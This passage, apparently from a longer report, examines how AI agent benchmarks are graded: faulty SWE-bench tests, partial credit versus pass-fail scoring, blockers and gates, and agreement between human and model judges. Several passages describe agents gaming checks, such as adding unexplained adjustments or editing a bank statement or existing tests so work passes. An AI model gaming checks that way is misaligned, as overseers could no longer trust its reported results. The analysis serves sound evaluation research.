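An agent's score can be too high if the tests miss errors, or too low if they fail valid work. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench failed valid work, and created the Verified version to remove this problem. In 2024 its reviewers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might unfairly fail a valid solution. Three developers rated the seriousness of each flaw in a task from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them gave a 2 or higher.

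Even this strict screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a valid solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the issue never mentioned.

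One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The agent has to make a diagram generator take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails. In another task, from the mathematics library sympy, the human fix resolved three separate issues, but the agent is given only one of them. Agents often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

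OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models were failing, and unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, if all the unaudited tasks are sound. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated earlier after closely reading 40 unsolved tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

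METR also looked for false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and METR used a different standard from OpenAI. Its maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether a solution works, and a working patch may still not be mergeable. Allowing for these false fails made little difference to METR's main result.

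Unfair tests also give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A pass on that task is better evidence of what was in the training data than of the model's ability to fix bugs.

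OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed faults in 200 of the flagged tasks, and a separate panel of engineers confirmed faults in 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, but others were too weak and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

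The best models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can easily recalculate the scores with the broken tasks removed.

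### Would a graded score have helped?

The obvious graded score is the share of tests passed. It wouldn't have revealed the false passes, because a patch that passes every test scores 100%. It would also give credit to a patch that changes nothing, since that patch passes all the regression tests. On the pylint task, a valid patch with a different function name would get no credit for the tests in the affected file, because an import error would stop them from running. Partial credit would have helped on the sympy task, but the agent would still have lost points for two problems that nobody had told it about.

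The main fault was therefore in the criterion. The company could misjudge the reconciliation in the same way if it replaced its reviewer with a script that checks only the totals. An agent could make the totals agree by adding an unexplained adjustment, and the workbook would get full marks on any scale. The script might also look for a column called "Unmatched items" and fail a good workbook that calls them "Open items". The maintainers' ratings and METR's repair times were informative because people graded the work against a better criterion.

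Adding pass-fail tests can improve the criterion without a graded scale. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes requirements from real reviewers' comments, such as keeping an interface compatible with older code, and adds a separate pass-fail test for each. Of the 644 repairs by four models that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) failed the test for the reviewer's requirement, even though the requirement was part of the task.

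FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A language model can adapt the tests to the function names the agent chose, so that they don't fail valid work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) is stricter, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%.

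But a maintainer's criterion can also be disputed. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the patch fails because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. Developers would disagree about whether that is a sound objection or another overly strict test.

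A merge doesn't prove that the work is finished either. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' patches as for the people's. The company with the reconciliation agent would need to record how often it corrects workbooks after filing them, since its accountants can also miss errors.

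## How should the parts of a task be combined into one result?

Even if all ten checks on the reconciliation measure the right things, someone has to combine their verdicts into one result. Compensatory scoring lets strength on one part of the work make up for weakness on another, as when the company averages the ten checks. Conjunctive scoring requires every part to pass separately.

Zieky and Perie give the example of a mathematics test with pass marks of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under conjunctive scoring because the geometry score is below its pass mark. Under compensatory scoring, the same student just passes because the total score of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks.

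How to combine the parts depends on whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Zieky and Perie think it often can in academic subjects, but they wouldn't let strong reading make up for an English learner's inability to speak the language. In the reconciliation, a clear explanation of a bank fee can't make up for a wrong closing balance, but it might make up for an untidy layout.

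### Why the least reliable part governs a conjunctive verdict

Compensatory scores also tend to be more reliable, because they are based on more questions. If a student has to pass every part, the result depends heavily on the part that the test measures least reliably.

Suppose a student's true ability is two points above the pass mark in both algebra and geometry. The algebra test is long and has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of one point. The geometry test is short and has a standard error of four points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the student passes algebra 98% of the time, geometry 69% of the time, and both 68% of the time. Removing all error from the algebra test would raise the chance of passing both only to 69%, but halving the error in geometry would raise it to 82%. Judging the student on the sum of the two scores would raise the chance of passing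 to 83% without changing either test.

If a task passes only when every part passes, each added part makes failure more likely. Assuming errors are independent, an agent that fails 5% of checks passes a ten-check task only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The grader makes mistakes too. If it is right about each check 98% of the time, all ten verdicts are right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

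With both kinds of error, the chance that the grader passes any one check is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932. The grader's mistakes lower the agent's average score from 95% to 93.2% but lower the share of workbooks that pass all ten checks from 60% to 49%. Most of these mistakes are false fails. A faultless workbook fails 18% of the time, while a workbook with exactly one fault passes less than 2% of the time, because the grader would have to miss the fault and judge the other nine checks correctly.

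Real errors aren't independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks and concluded that an agent that makes a mistake tends to persist in it. As with the audit workpapers, such clustering produces more perfect results and more very bad ones than this arithmetic suggests for a given average score.

### Points, trees and weighted sums

Many AI benchmarks use compensatory scores. They differ in how they choose the weights and in what they do about serious faults.

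HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, and an answer with that fault "meets" the criterion and loses the points. The score is:

score = (sum of the points for every criterion met) / (sum of all positive points)

A result below 0 counts as 0. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *M★*, use the same formula for legal and financial questions.

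Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* how it worked for their own medical assistant. A doctor asked about a haemophilia patient whose joint was still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure was falling.

| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No |
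| Fails to tell the doctor to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The answer earns 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, so its score is 0. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored 7/25, or 28%. Points from other criteria can offset the penalty. If the answer had also given a dose, it would have scored 5/25, or 20%, even though the doctor still wouldn't have known to call for help.

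Other medical benchmarks do use a veto. In *GAPS* (2025), any critical error reduces the whole score to zero. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) lists failure conditions that force the lowest score on a five-point scale, so good work elsewhere can't offset a critical error.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) separates omissions from errors. On most of its scales, an answer gets 1 for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets, 0 for each omission and −0.5 for each error. One model's answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 7, or 35.71%. This distinction would suit the reconciliation, where a blank explanation does less harm than a wrong one because an accountant can see the blank.

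PaperBench arranges its many pass-fail checks in a tree. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, start from the whole replication, divide it into the paper's main contributions, and keep dividing until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are called leaves. Every branch then gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

score of a branch = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

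Here *sᵢ* is the score of each part and *wᵢ* is its weight. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. Each has three equally weighted leaves: the code looks correct, the code ran, and the results match the paper's. An agent passes the first two leaves for the main experiment and only the first for the minor one. Its score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 4, or 58%, although it passed only half of the leaves.

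The tree also keeps a long list of small checks from automatically dominating the score. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check whether the agent's code ran and 22 check the results. If every leaf counted equally, the results would make up about 1% of the score, but in the tree their share depends on the weights the rubric's writers chose.

Khanal and colleagues' Graceful Degradation Score (GDS) is simpler. Each task has three to six subtasks, and their weights add up to 1:

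GDS = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, where *cᵢ* is 1 if the agent completed subtask *i* correctly and 0 otherwise

In one task, the agent must fix a program that sends too many queries to a database. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries earns 0.35, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests earn 0.20 each. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries, but damages the data and fails the tests, scores 0.60, even though the program's owner might well have preferred no fix at all.

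In that study, the graded score (GDS) and the pass rate differed little. On the longest tasks, the ten models averaged a GDS of 0.59 and completed 53% of the tasks, so failed runs earned only about 0.13 on average. Partial credit matters much more when agents often do a large part of the work without finishing it.

### Partial credit with essential requirements

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine partial credit with essential requirements. Their benchmark has 100 programming tasks, and an engineer who knows the codebase wrote the request and the grading criteria for each. The criteria have weights that add up to 1. The engineer can mark some of them as blockers, which the work must pass, and can add gates, which are conditions that carry no weight. One gate requires the agent to leave the project's existing tests unchanged. The score is:

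- 0, if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ *wᵢcᵢ* and a cap, if a blocker fails
- Σ *wᵢcᵢ* otherwise

If a change earns 0.85 from its weighted criteria but fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.60, it scores 0.60. It scores 0 if the agent also edited the existing tests.

| Model | Runs with full credit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7% |
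| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% |

Vrdoljak and colleagues use partial credit because a pass-fail score would place the last four models between 1.0% and 3.8%. With partial credit, those models score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini is clearly ahead of the other three. But with partial credit alone, a change could score well while missing an essential property. The blockers and gates represent the conditions under which a maintainer would refuse to merge a change, whatever its other merits.

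Gemini's average score was 7.5 points higher than DeepSeek's, but each model produced at least one fully correct solution on nine tasks. Gemini's lead would therefore matter less to someone who can only use finished work. DeepSeek earned full credit three times as often as Qwen, although DeepSeek's average score was a point lower.

Failed blockers lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and failed gates reduced another 80 to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9, but the ranking of the seven models would have stayed the same. The rules can, however, completely change the result on a single task. In a task about cancelling jobs, which Vrdoljak and colleagues present as the clearest example of the gates' effect, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek averaged 75.6%.

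A wrong verdict on a blocker or gate can affect the result far more than a wrong verdict on an ordinary criterion, so these checks need to be especially reliable. In this benchmark, 90 of the 100 tasks use only automated checks with no model judge, and model-judged criteria carry less than 1% of the total weight.

### Does partial credit reward the wrong things?

Partial credit can give an agent points for easy steps or even for no work, as with the SWE-bench patch that changes nothing. Before using a task, ExpertCrowd-SWE rules out credit for no work by checking that the untouched code and a comment-only change both score 0. It also checks that the engineer's own solution scores 1.

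This still leaves points for steps that take some work but are much easier than the rest. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code and 24.4% on the full test, which also requires the code to run and produce the right results. If every agent completes the easy steps, those points raise all the scores equally and don't affect the comparison. But they also make it misleading to read 43% as "almost half of the paper replicated". An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving easy steps little weight or turning them into gates, which earn no points.

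The weights are also debatable. PaperBench weights its requirements by importance, not difficulty, and an author of each paper helped develop its rubric. Starace and colleagues still concede that many other rubrics for the same papers would be "no less valid".

Every way of combining the parts assumes something about their importance. An unweighted average treats all ten checks on the reconciliation as equally important. An all-or-nothing rule treats each check as essential, which is a stronger and often less plausible assumption. Evaluators can test whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. If one agent passes every check that another passes, plus one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. A single workbook's score is more sensitive to the weights. A workbook that fails only one check scores 95% if that check has a weight of 5%, and 80% if the weight is 20%.

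The company could also base its weights on evidence. It could record how many minutes an accountant needs to repair each kind of fault and make the weights proportional to those times. Every lost point would then represent the same amount of repair time.

Some results are better left uncombined. PolyWorkBench (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 67 workplace tasks in ten languages, uses a weighted sum of pass-fail checks as its main score. It reports test results and a model judge's ratings separately. The tests largely repeat what the main score covers, and the judge's ratings cluster at two levels, so including those ratings in an average could distort the ranking.

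The most serious objection to partial credit is that the parts of some tasks have no value unless the whole task is completed. A payment doesn't reach the supplier if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. Starace and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in PaperBench, whose rubrics don't specify exactly which requirements depend on which others. An agent can earn credit on PaperBench for code that never leads to a result.

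If the parts are worthless separately, as in an account number, the evaluator should treat them as one criterion that is either met or not. If most parts have some value but a few are indispensable, blockers suit the task better. Partial credit can also measure progress towards a result that nobody can use yet. Starace and colleagues could have graded only whether the results matched, since that is what replication means, but they added credit for writing and running the code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. This helps developers see how close their agents are to replicating papers, but it doesn't make an incomplete replication more useful to someone who needs the results.

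### Which check did the reconciliation agent fail?

Parts of the reconciliation are useful on their own, because an accountant can finish a workbook that has one fault. But a score of nine out of ten means different things depending on which check failed.

Suppose the company gives its ten checks weights that add up to 100. The closing balance has 20, outside evidence for payments has 15, the column layout has 5, and the other seven share 60. The company then tries three ways of combining them:

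- A weighted sum, as in the Graceful Degradation Score.
- Points with penalties, as in HealthBench. The company deducts 50 points if the workbook reports a wrong closing balance, and 20 if it presents the company's own records as outside evidence.
- A weighted sum with blockers, as in ExpertCrowd-SWE. The closing balance and the outside evidence are blockers, with a cap of 60%.

| The one check that failed | Weighted sum | Points with penalties | Weighted sum with blockers |
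|---|---|---|---|
| Column layout | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Outside evidence | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Closing balance | 80% | 30% | 60% |

An unweighted average would give all three workbooks 90%, and an all-or-nothing rule would fail all three. With a pass mark of 80%, all three pass under the weighted sum, but only the workbook with the layout fault passes under the other two rules. The workbook with the list of receipts, which failed on outside evidence, therefore passes or fails depending on how the company combines the same ten verdicts.

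The cap has to be chosen together with the pass mark. A cap of 60% makes the closing balance an absolute requirement if the pass mark is 80%, but not if the pass mark is 50%. Penalties have the same limitation, since a workbook can still pass if the penalty is too small.

The company could also add a gate requiring the agent to leave the bank's files unchanged. An agent that edited the company's copy of the bank statement until the totals agreed would then score zero.

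Blockers could also reduce the false fails in the earlier example, where the company required all ten checks and so held back 30 workbooks that had passed nine and that its accountants would have filed. If many of those 30 had failed only a check like column layout, the rule with blockers and an 80% pass mark would let the company file them while still holding back the workbook with the list of receipts.

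## Do judges agree more on pass or fail than on a scale?

Evaluators often choose pass-fail criteria over ratings because they expect judges to agree on them more. Judges do give identical answers more often when they have only two to choose from, but partly because fewer options make chance matches more likely. On borderline work, two judges with nearly the same opinion can still give opposite verdicts. For example, the rule with blockers holds back the workbook with the list of receipts only because the reviewer decided that the list isn't outside evidence, and another accountant might have accepted it.

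### How to measure agreement

Suppose an accountant and an AI model each mark the same 100 workbooks as pass or fail. Raw agreement is the share of workbooks they mark the same way. It can be high by chance when nearly all the work fails, as with the Remote Labor Index, or nearly all of it passes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

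Researchers who use macro F1 treat one judge, usually the person, as correct. The F1 score for passes is twice the number of workbooks that both judges passed, divided by the total number of passes the two judges gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

| | Mixed workbooks | Mostly good workbooks |
|---|---|---|
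| Both pass | 50 | 90 |
| Both fail | 30 | 5 |
| Only the accountant passes | 10 | 2 |
| Only the model passes | 10 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For the mixed workbooks, each judge passes 60, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. The F1 score is 100/120 = 0.83 for passes and 60/80 = 0.75 for fails, which average 0.79.

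The numbers for the mostly good workbooks come from *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* (Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024), which applies them to 100 people taking an examination twice. Raw agreement is 15 points higher than for the mixed workbooks, but kappa is only slightly higher, because judges who pass nearly everything would agree 86% of the time by chance. Wolkowitz and Smith describe this as a paradox and a reason why licensing examiners rarely use kappa. Those examiners want to know what share of candidates would get the same result again, and 95% answers that question well. The company instead wants a judge that finds the few bad workbooks. Of the ten workbooks that at least one judge failed, both judges failed only five, and kappa reflects this. For the Remote Labor Index, kappa would be close to zero.

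On a rating scale, ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa increases the penalty with the distance between the ratings, usually with its square. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls it an error to use unweighted kappa for ordered ratings. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 report no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole.

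### Does partial credit make judges disagree?

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that judges agree more on pass or fail than on a scale. Its benchmark has 101 requests for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for judging the reports. Three agents produced 303 reports, which nine expert annotators judged. Three model judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

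Agreement between people and models, measured by macro F1, was higher with two verdicts (0.72 to 0.76) than with three (0.53 to 0.57). Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

But they got the two-way verdicts by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", rather than by asking the judges a separate two-way question. This turned every disagreement between those two verdicts into an agreement, although the judges' original verdicts still differed. Macro F1 also depends on the number of categories. A judge who guesses at random among equally common verdicts scores about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three, a gap of 17 points that has nothing to do with ambiguity. This gap shrinks as judges improve, so it probably doesn't explain all of the study's average difference of 19 points, but it does make that difference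 a poor measure of how confusing partial credit is.

The claim about discriminative power has better support, though the evidence comes from only three agents. They rank in the same order with or without partial credit, and the gap between the best and worst is 11.1 points with it and 12.8 points without it.

A fairer comparison applies several measures of agreement to the same three-way ratings. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for this. Its judges scored agents' use of software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, such as whether the agent chose the right tools. The table uses the verdicts of the two judges that agreed most, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

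| Way of counting | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels, all disagreements equal | 87.9% | 0.61 |
| Two levels, 0.5 counts as a fail | 90.0% | 0.67 |
| Two levels, 0.5 counts as a pass | 97.2% | 0.47 |
| Three levels, near misses count a quarter as much | | 0.68 |

Counting 0.5 as a fail raises kappa from 0.61 to 0.67. Keeping all three levels and treating one-level disagreements as small errors raises it just as much, so this evidence suggests that partial credit barely reduces agreement. Counting 0.5 as a pass gives the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa, because nearly everything then passes and the two judges agree on only about a third of the fails that either one gives. Here, whether 0.5 counts as a pass or a fail affects agreement more than whether the judges have a middle level.

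The middle level accounts for most of the visible disagreement. In 94.7% of the cases where these two judges differed, at least one had given a 0.5. But removing the middle level helps only if the judges use the same threshold for a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 70.3% of their verdicts, and they differed mainly because GPT-OSS-20B often gave 0.5 where Claude gave 1. Counting every 0.5 as a fail would raise their agreement only to about 73%.

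Verma and colleagues recommend keeping the three levels, because reducing them to two completely changed their ranking of judges. This is also weak evidence, because they turned each 0.5 into whichever verdict matched the reference answer, so the judges that had given 0.5 most often gained the most.

Pass-fail criteria can also improve agreement by making the question more specific. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues raised agreement between raters significantly when they broke ratings on broad dimensions into many narrow yes-or-no criteria. For the reconciliation, this would mean replacing "How well documented is the workbook?" with questions like "Does each unmatched payment have an explanation?". Some or all of the improvement may come from the narrower questions, which could also be answered on a scale.

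*Autorubric* (2026) shows why the two effects are hard to separate. On criteria with ordered levels, its model judge gave exactly the right rating 44% of the time and was within one level 87% of the time. On factual criteria, it was exactly right 87% of the time. *Autorubric* doesn't use these figures to argue for yes-or-no criteria everywhere, because the factual criteria asked about different things. An experiment could separate the effects by having some judges give pass-fail verdicts and others rate the same work, then converting the ratings to verdicts at a pass mark chosen in advance.

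### How long should a scale be?

If an evaluator uses a scale, a short one seems to work best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could have expressed the same opinions on all three. The study had no pass-fail condition. *PersistBench* (2026) compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples, and its three model judges agreed most on the 5-point version. Part of that result is due to chance, since exact matches are more likely with fewer options.

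Even people often give different scores on a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared individual raters with the rounded average of their colleagues on six sets of ordered ratings. The raters matched that average between 51% and 73% of the time.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on agreement between models. On all seven of its sets with ordered ratings, the model judges agreed more with one another than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities without explanation. Other model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, while independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. This adds to the doubt about whether Kassab's five models were independent judges.

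### Small differences of opinion, opposite verdicts

*The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* provides evidence against pass-fail verdicts. Zunic, co-founder of Browser Use, which sells software for agents that work in a web browser, reports running one judge four times on the same records of agents' work, changing only a setting that should have made no difference. The share of passes varied by 20 percentage points, while the average score on a 0–100 scale varied by half a point.

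In a separate test, eleven judges graded 104 finished runs. All eleven passed 48 of the runs and failed 9, but they split on the other 47. The strictest judge passed 62.5% of the runs and the most lenient passed 83.7%. In one run, the agent had to open a recommended page on a website, find a top contributor and report how many followers that person had. The recommendations were behind a login, so the agent used a public page instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed this run and six failed it. Zunic would give it about 60 out of 100 and says one could argue for 45.

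Pass-fail verdicts amplify small changes when many scores lie near the pass mark. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, lowering them all by one point would lower the pass rate by about one percentage point. If they followed a bell curve centred on the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 10, the pass rate would fall by about four points. Zunic reports a far larger ratio of 40 to 1. That would require a fifth of the runs to score almost exactly at the pass mark, or large changes in individual scores that cancelled out in the average but not in the pass rate. The post doesn't give the scores, so we can't tell which happened. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size may be specific to this benchmark.

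Academic studies have found the same kind of instability. *Judged in Company* (2026) had models judge each item in six batches, alongside different items. Depending on the model and the task, between 24.5% and 49.9% of the items did not get the same decision in all six. The study assumed that each item has a position on a continuous scale and that the judge's decision depends on whether that position is above a threshold. This assumption predicted the share of unstable items to within 0.4 percentage points on average. These judges therefore behave as if they rate each item on a scale and report only whether the rating is above a threshold.

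*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same judgments on unchanged answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the average score was 9.58 out of 10, give or take 0.04. But when the study compared two models' scores on a single task, the higher-scoring model changed between runs in 5.39% of comparisons. This differs slightly from Zunic's comparison, because an average over many tasks is steadier than a result on one task, whatever the format. But it also shows that small changes in scores can reverse a verdict when two results are close.

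Numerical ratings are noisy too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had each judge rate the same response ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score. But numbers let a reader see whether the judge's ratings varied between 58 and 62 or between 20 and 90. The maintainers' ratings of the human patches were useful for the same reason.

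### When changing the judge changes the leader

*Bank-World* seems to show the opposite. It ran four models on 25 banking tasks in which a simulated colleague supplies information and revises instructions. Each model made eight attempts at each task. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts, then Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same saved work. Both judges were among the four models tested.

| | Sol as judge | Opus as judge |
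|---|---|---|
| Average score of Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 |
| Average score of Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 |
| Leader on average score | Opus | Gemini |
| Leader on full passes | Opus | Opus |

Changing the judge changed which model led on the graded score but not which had the most full passes. Gemini's lead on the graded score under the second judge was only 0.005. Under the first judge, Opus had 88 full passes out of 200, and GPT-6.1 Sol was second with 85. The study found the differences between models on these tasks inconclusive by either measure, so the example can't show that pass-fail results are more robust. The Opus judge raised Gemini's average by more than it raised Opus's, which is somewhat reassuring about favouritism.

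The two judges also agreed closely, giving the same verdict on 96.4% of the criteria that needed a model's judgment, with a kappa of 0.88, and on 98.6% of the full-pass results. Few attempts were close enough to a full pass for the choice of judge to change the result. Under Sol's grading, 91 of the Opus attempts scored zero because a mandatory requirement failed or nothing else earned credit, 88 got full marks, and 21 landed in between. Pass-fail verdicts should be stable on a benchmark like this, unlike on Zunic's, where eleven judges split on 45% of the runs.

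### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators have compared the two formats for decades because examiners of clinical skills use both checklists and global ratings. In a global rating, the examiner uses a scale to score broader qualities such as efficiency.

In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) had 12 raters score videos of 12 students at four stations, which included haltering a cow and stitching skin. The checklists had 8 to 40 items. The rating forms listed six to eight qualities, each scored from 1 to 5. Reliability here means how consistently the scores separate stronger students from weaker ones across raters and stations. Its maximum is 1.

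| | Checklist | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raters new to these examinations | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Experienced raters | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The global ratings were more reliable than the checklist scores in both groups. But the raters always filled in the checklist first, which may have made their ratings more careful. The reliability figures also leave out differences in strictness, because a strict rater who scores every student doesn't change how the students rank. Among the experienced raters, strictness accounted for 16% of the variation in global ratings and 4% of the variation in checklist scores.

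An examiner's strictness matters when that examiner's score alone decides who passes. In the published figures, a single experienced rater at four stations had a reliability of 0.69 with global ratings and 0.51 with checklists. Counting differences in strictness as error lowers these to about 0.48 and 0.44, so global ratings lose most of their advantage. They were better for ranking the students, but not much better for comparing one examiner's scores with a fixed pass mark.

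The task can matter more than the format. *Ready to run the wards?* measured how closely two raters' scores correlated on four clinical tasks:

| Task | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a patient's history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Inserting a drip | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Neither format consistently produces more agreement between judges, and agreement differs far more between history taking and inserting a drip than between formats. Inserting a drip has a fixed sequence of visible steps, while there are many good ways to take a history. The reconciliation is probably similar, and judges should agree easily on the closing balance in either format but less easily on the quality of an explanation.

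Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, suggest using both formats. In their study of 93 medical students at 20 stations, checklist scores and ratings shared between 35% and 87% of their variation. Where the two agree poorly, Khan and Khan would let the checklist decide most results and use the rating for borderline students. This sensibly combines a firm list of requirements with an expert's overall impression. But a weak correlation doesn't show which score is wrong, so the proposal needs evidence about how the students later perform.

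### When both verdicts are reasonable

Disagreement between judges, which has counted as error so far, can also come from unclear wording. Two competent accountants can disagree about the list of receipts because the criterion requires "outside evidence" without defining it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two sources of this problem. An instruction can be ambiguous because it leaves out context that would show what the person wanted. Zunic's task, for example, didn't specify what to do if the recommendations were behind a login. An instruction can also be vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "outside evidence".

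Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a forced choice hides whether judges disagree or consider both verdicts reasonable. Suppose ten accountants review the workbook, and six fail it while four pass it. The six may be sure that it fails and the four sure that it passes, or all ten may consider both verdicts reasonable and have simply picked one. The record is the same either way. An evaluator who takes the majority verdict as correct will count a model judge's "pass" as a mistake, even though no accountant would object to it in the second case.

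Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every verdict they find reasonable. The evaluator can then tell apart real differences of interpretation, careless mistakes and arbitrary choices between acceptable answers. A third option, "maybe", would record the same information if raters always used it when both verdicts seemed reasonable. "Partially satisfied" is different because it describes how much of the work is done, not whether the criterion is ambiguous. For example, every judge may agree that a workbook that explains half its differences is partly done. If a rubric doesn't explain its middle level, judges may use it for both purposes, which could explain some of the disagreement in ResearchRubrics.

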